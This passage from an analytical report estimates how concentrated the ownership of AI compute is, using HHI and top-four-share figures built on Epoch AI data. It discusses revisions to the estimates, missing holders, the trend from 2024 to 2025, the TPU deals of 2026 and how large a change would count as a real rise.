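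| Oracle's Nvidia chips also counted in the residual | 1,132 | 62.7% |

The January revision raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36 percent but the estimated number of chips by only 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's changelog. Experts had told Epoch that Google switches to new versions faster than the old model assumed, so more of the chips were powerful recent ones. An interval for the number of chips would not have reflected an error this size. The old capacity estimate of about 2.74 million H100e (the current 3.73 million divided by 1.36) is also well below the current interval's lower end of 3.07 million.

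The Trainium2 error was larger in relative terms, but correcting it moved the HHI by only 11 points because Amazon's share is so near the threshold. The correction removed about 0.74 million H100e, nearly a quarter of Amazon's holding. The error matters more for judging the estimates' reliability than for measuring concentration. In January, Epoch AI wrote in its table that it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million of these chips. After Amazon announced the actual number, Epoch AI published a model based on the earlier data-centre evidence, with wide ranges for each input. The model gives an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The actual number is near the bottom of that interval, so the earlier evidence was compatible with it.

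The Oracle error, which probably explains the older "two-thirds" figure for the hyperscalers, came from Epoch AI counting about a million H100e twice, not from uncertain evidence. Correcting it raised the HHI by about 115 points, as much as a large revision to Google's chip count, although it changed no company's estimated holding. No simulation would have captured the error, because a simulation varies the inputs but repeats any mistake in the code.

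Another bug had almost no effect because Epoch AI could check the result against an Nvidia disclosure. Its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered its chip count. Fixing the bug produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total nearly the same. No similar disclosure exists for TPUs, so errors in their price or mix can carry directly into Google's share.

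The two large corrections, of 111 and 115 points, came less than three months apart. Neither is much smaller than the 142 points allowed above, so the range is not overcautious. A careful reader might widen the TPU interval by half to allow for another revision like January's, which would make the HHI range about 1,080 to 1,440.

### Missing holders and missing chips

Economists have studied what to do when some shares are unknown, which is a different problem from having uncertain estimates of them. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, give strict limits for the HHI when only the four largest shares are available. The lower limit treats everyone else as tiny. The upper limit makes as many of the others as possible equal to the fourth-largest holder. The baseline's top four have squared shares that sum to 1,195, and the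 remaining 34.1 percent has room for two more holders of Meta's size and one slightly smaller. The upper limit is therefore

$$1{,}195 + 2 \times 11.5^2 + 11.1^2 \approx 1{,}584$$

This range of almost 400 points is wider than the range from errors in the chip counts, even with the top four shares treated as exact. Knowing the holdings of Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI, and the total for China, removes much of this uncertainty.

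Strict limits don't distinguish likely values from unlikely ones. *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information* (Nauenberg, Basu and Chand, 1997) uses combinatorics to estimate how much the unattributed part of a market adds to the index. *Simulation of a Hirschman-Herfindahl index without complete market share information* (2004) uses maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the observed data most probable. Its approach is meant for health-care markets where survey respondents can reliably name only the three or four largest firms.

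A simple calculation in the same spirit would suit the sixth step of the simulation. If a residual with share $r$ is divided at random among $n$ owners, with every possible division equally likely, it adds on average

$$\frac{2r^2}{n+1}$$

points to the HHI. The baseline's residual of 16.6 percent would add 26 points if it had 20 owners and 13 if it had 40. Both are well below the 69 points that it could add if no hidden owner is larger than CoreWeave.

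Individual shares can also be estimated from published summaries. *Estimating the Size Distribution of Firms Using Government Summary Statistics* does this for 20 industries by choosing the distribution that fits the published figures while assuming as little else as possible. Statistical tests could not distinguish the estimated distributions from the real ones. This method would be useful for a date when only the hyperscalers' combined share of compute was available, but individual estimates exist for the end of 2025 and contain more information.

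Omitting holders can distort a concentration index more than measuring them badly. Federal Reserve (2023) research compared concentration ratios from Compustat, a database of company accounts, with ratios from the US Economic Census. The correlation for top-four shares in 2002 was only 10 percent at the broadest level of industry detail. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026), by contrast, finds that the HHI can withstand many omissions. It simulates adding overlooked news outlets of median size to each country's market. If the added outlets all have different owners, the HHI stays fairly stable until they exceed half the number observed. If one owner has them all, it stays stable even beyond that, because the larger market and the large new holder push the HHI in opposite directions.

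That stability wouldn't carry over to AI compute if the missing chips were a substantial part of capacity. A median-sized news outlet presumably has a small audience, so adding many of them need not enlarge the market much. Epoch AI puts the chip designers missing from the count at no more than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they supply that much and many small owners hold the chips, every known share shrinks by a tenth and the HHI falls by 19 percent, to about 1,010. If one new owner holds them all, that owner adds 100 points and the index is about 1,110. Cambricon, one designer that the ownership data omits, sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, each worth about a quarter of an H100. Including those chips would lower the HHI by only about 4 points.

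The final table adds these omissions to the errors in the counted chips. It uses 5 percent for the missing designers, which is half of Epoch AI's ceiling. The lower bound assumes that these designers' chips belong to many small owners.

| What the range allows for | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the counted chips | 1,120–1,400 | 63–69% |
| Also hidden owners up to CoreWeave's size | 1,120–1,470 | 63–69% |
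| Also 5 percent of compute from missing designers | 1,010–1,470 | 60–69% |

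## Can the estimates show whether concentration is rising?

Concentration among owners probably rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but by only slightly more than the error in measuring the change. No one has published ownership shares for 2026 yet, but most of the year's known events point towards lower concentration.

### The rise from 63 to 71 percent

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The published trend gives only the combined share. If the five companies divided it in the same proportions at both dates, their part of the HHI in early 2024 was

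$$1{,}223 \times \left(\frac{63}{71}\right)^2 \approx 963$$

where 1,223 is what they contribute to the baseline. CoreWeave would add a few points.

| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (millions of H100e) | about 2.5 | 20.1 |
| Hyperscalers' share | 63% | 71% |
| TPUs as a share of the stock | 13% | 19% |
| HHI | about 970 | 1,248 |
| Top-four share | about 58% | 66% |

The early stock and its TPU share are sums from the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They suggest that Google's own chips account for 5 or 6 of the 8 points. The hyperscalers' other chips rose only from about 50 to 52 percent of the stock.

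### Does the rise exceed the error?

A change can be easier to measure than a level. If an estimate is wrong by the same amount at two dates, the difference between them is still right. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be half the widths of the 90% ranges at the two dates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. For roughly bell-shaped errors, the range for the change has a half-width of

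$$w_{\Delta} = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 2\rho\, w_1 w_2}$$

When the two ranges are equally wide, the change is more certain than either level only if the correlation is above 0.5.

Epoch AI's mistake with Oracle's chips is an example of a shared error. The figures of 63 and 71 percent are 3 and about 4 points higher than those in Epoch AI's newsletter, which apparently predate the correction. The mistake therefore changed both levels by more than it changed the rise between them.

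Other errors mainly affect the earlier date. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, a year later than Nvidia's chips, and it starts the trend in 2024 because totals built on less than a year of past data are unstable. If Google had another half a million older TPUs, each as fast as a TPU v4, they would add only 70,000 H100e. That would raise the hyperscalers' share by one point in early 2024 but by only about a tenth of a point at the end of 2025, so the 8-point rise would shrink to about 7 points.

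Dividing Nvidia's early sales among buyers is a bigger problem. Nearly two-thirds of the early-2024 stock dates from before 2024, and for that period Epoch AI extrapolates the hyperscalers' shares backwards from later analyst estimates. A rough reconstruction, which applies the 2024 shares to all of Nvidia's earlier sales outside China and adds the other chips in the January table, gives the hyperscalers 58 or 59 percent of the early-2024 stock, compared with Epoch AI's 63 percent. Epoch AI may have used larger early shares or revised the data since January. With the lower starting figure, the rise would be 12 or 13 points.

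The rise would disappear only if the five companies had bought about 19 percentage points more of Nvidia's 2022 and 2023 output outside China than Epoch AI assumes, which seems unlikely. Nvidia said cloud service providers supplied about 45 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50 percent for most of the following year, which also suggests a rising share.

The end-2025 share is uncertain by about 3 points either way, mostly because of uncertainty in the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia's chips. Doubling the allowance for that share at the earlier date makes the starting figure uncertain by about 6 points. If the errors at the two dates are unrelated, the rise is 8 points, plus or minus 7. Any error shared by both dates would narrow that range. We can therefore be fairly confident that the share rose, but the increase could be anything from trivial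 to nearly twice the published figure.

### Stock and purchases

A rising share of the stock doesn't mean that purchases are becoming more concentrated. If a fraction $f$ of the stock is new since the last estimate, and a group bought a share $p$ of the new chips, its share of the stock is

$$s_{new} = (1-f)\,s_{old} + f\,p$$

Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the stock grew from 2.5 to 20.1 million H100e, so $f$ is 0.88. Solving for $p$ shows that the hyperscalers bought an average of 72 percent of the new compute over those seven quarters. By the end, they owned 71 percent of the stock. If they kept buying 72 percent of new compute, their share would level off after rising one more point, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from its rise from 63 to 71 percent.

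The stock index also responds quickly to a change in buying. The January table implies a stock of about 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024. The stock nearly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute held at the end of that year had been added during it. A holder's share of the stock therefore moved about two-thirds of the way from its old value to the holder's share of 2025 purchases. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Slower growth means that old chips influence the index for longer.

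Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2026 are an example of such a change. Its data-centre revenue grew 22 percent in three months, and it said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five hyperscalers' share of that revenue to 53 percent for the quarter, while its estimates for earlier in 2025 add up to 59 or 60 percent. If the previous quarter's revenue was 100 and the hyperscalers supplied 59 of it, they supplied about 65 of the new total of 122. Their spending would then have risen by about 10 percent, while everyone else's rose from 41 to 57, or by about 40 percent.

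That is a large shift in buying, but one quarter of it barely changes how the stock is distributed. Nvidia was selling about 3 million H100e a quarter, so a drop of 6 percentage points in the hyperscalers' share moves 0.18 million H100e from them to smaller owners. This is 0.9 percent of the baseline stock and lowers the HHI by about 30 points.

The effect grows if the pattern lasts. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that ordinary computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026. If Nvidia kept supplying about two-thirds of new compute and the hyperscalers' share of its sales stayed 6 points lower all year, the hyperscalers' share of the world's stock would end the year 2.5 points lower than otherwise, and the HHI would be about 85 points lower.

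An index of purchases would therefore show rising concentration earlier than an index of the stock, but it would also give more false alarms. Epoch AI may overestimate the hyperscalers' purchases in any given quarter, because chips spend time with server makers before they reach the final buyer. Nvidia's and Broadcom's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, and Epoch AI spreads their sales evenly over each period, which blurs sudden changes. xAI's chips mostly enter the data when a site comes online, so its recorded purchases appear in sudden jumps. An index based on four quarters of purchases avoids much of this noise and still reacts faster than an index of the stock.

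### Why the older estimates don't fit

The series is hard to extend with Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, which cover chips sold from the beginning of 2022 to the middle of 2024. Both are in H100e, but only the 2024 estimates base it on 16-bit speed. This difference is the smallest obstacle, since most chips have the same value relative to an H100 at either precision.

The method differs more. The older estimate counts every Nvidia AI chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100, including the weakened versions for China, and gives about 3 million H100e of Nvidia compute. The January 2026 table gives about 2.6 million for the same period. The older estimate also leaves out AMD, Amazon's own chips and Huawei, which make up between 10 and 15 percent of the mid-2024 stock in the newer data, depending on how many early Trainium2s are counted. Leaving them out shrinks the total, which raises the shares of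 the remaining companies. The older estimate covers only Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so it has no figure for Oracle or for the five hyperscalers together.

Even without these differences, the ranges would be too wide to show whether concentration is rising. In the older model, the largest customer's share of Nvidia's revenue ranges from 12 to 25 percent. Nvidia supplied about four-fifths of the compute in that estimate, so this customer's Nvidia chips alone could be 10 to 20 percent of the total. Squaring that share gives about 100 to 400 points. This range of about 300 points for one company is as large as the estimated rise in the HHI since early 2024.

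### What has happened in 2026?

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership trend because the data weren't final. None of the findings in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between mid-September and 3 December 2026 updates the ownership shares, so they can't be used to recalculate either index for 2026. Sales figures and announced deals at least indicate whether concentration is rising or falling.

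Google's growing TPU production does not necessarily raise concentration, because other chip sales have been growing as well. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. If total additions grew 2.5-fold from the third quarter of 2025, they were about 9.5 million H100e, and TPUs made up 21 percent of them, the same share as a year earlier.

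Google no longer keeps all of these chips. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of 2026 TPU production. Subtracting that and adding Google's purchases from Nvidia at their recent rate would give Google 22 to 25 percent of new compute. Google had 24.8 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, so its share of the stock is probably flat or falling slightly.

Anthropic's roughly 600,000 TPUs have a large effect on the HHI for their number because they come from the largest holding, Google's. They equal about 1.4 million H100e, or 2.7 percent of a stock of 52 million. If Google would otherwise have kept its 24.8 percent share, moving those chips to Anthropic lowers the HHI by nearly 120 points.

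Whether Anthropic owns them is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the gigawatt arriving in 2026 as part of an agreement with Google Cloud, which sounds more like renting. The same doubt applies to the next deal, for about 3.5 GW from 2027. Broadcom's securities filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, says Anthropic "will access" this capacity "through Broadcom". At the TPUv7's efficiency, 3.5 GW is about 4.9 million H100e, nearly as much as Google owned in the baseline. Whether the index rises or falls could therefore depend on whether the contract has Anthropic owning this capacity or renting it.

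SemiAnalysis also names Meta as a large TPU customer. Chips that go from Google to Meta lower the index too, though by less than chips that go to a new owner. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the AI laboratories as "becoming hyperscalers". New owners make the stock less concentrated as long as each has less than about an eighth of it.

An index by user could rise in 2026 even if the index by owner falls, because a few developers may gain control over more of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, both faster than the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share of global compute within a few years.

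### What a warning series has to hold constant

The most important rule is to compare two dates only within the same version of the data. Someone who took the 60 percent for early 2024 from the newsletter and the 71 percent for the end of 2025 from the later page would find a rise of 11 points, but about 3 of those points would come from correcting a mistake. When Epoch AI revises a method, the old quarters have to be recalculated too.

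The unit, the list of chip designers, the treatment of China and the residual, and the rule for who counts as the owner all have to stay the same too. The ownership rule will be the hardest to keep consistent, now that TPUs have several buyers. If one edition credits every TPU to Google and the next credits some to Anthropic, the HHI falls by up to 120 points without any chip changing hands. The list of designers can still change when a new company becomes important, but its chips then have to be added to the earlier quarters as well.

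### How large a change would stand out?

The HHI at the end of 2025 is uncertain by about 142 points either way. If a later estimate is equally uncertain, the formula above gives the smallest change that would fall outside the 90% range.

| Correlation between the errors at the two dates | Smallest change in HHI that stands out |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | about 140 |
| 0.8 | about 90 |

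Nobody has published the correlation between the index's errors at different dates. It should be high for neighbouring quarters, which share most of their chips. It is lower for dates a year apart because most of the chips are new, although errors in the estimated prices, profit margins and customers' shares may persist. Epoch AI's code is public, so someone could measure the error in the index's change directly by calculating the index for both dates in each simulated draw and recording the difference.

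Until then, a rise of 150 points over a year is a reasonable threshold for estimates made with one consistent method, and 200 is safer if the method has changed. For the top-four share, the equivalent is 3 or 4 percentage points. The two changes worked out for 2026 are about 85 points from Nvidia's customers and nearly 120 from Anthropic's TPUs. Neither would be large enough alone, but together they would come to about 200. Even with the right threshold, a comparison of two years with the same concentration would show a false rise about one time in twenty.

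Mergers are an exception, because their effect on concentration can be calculated from a single set of estimates. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the baseline HHI would rise by 2 × 17.2 × 4.2, or about 145 points. The deal would raise concentration as soon as it closed, even though a difference of that size between two separate estimates could be noise.
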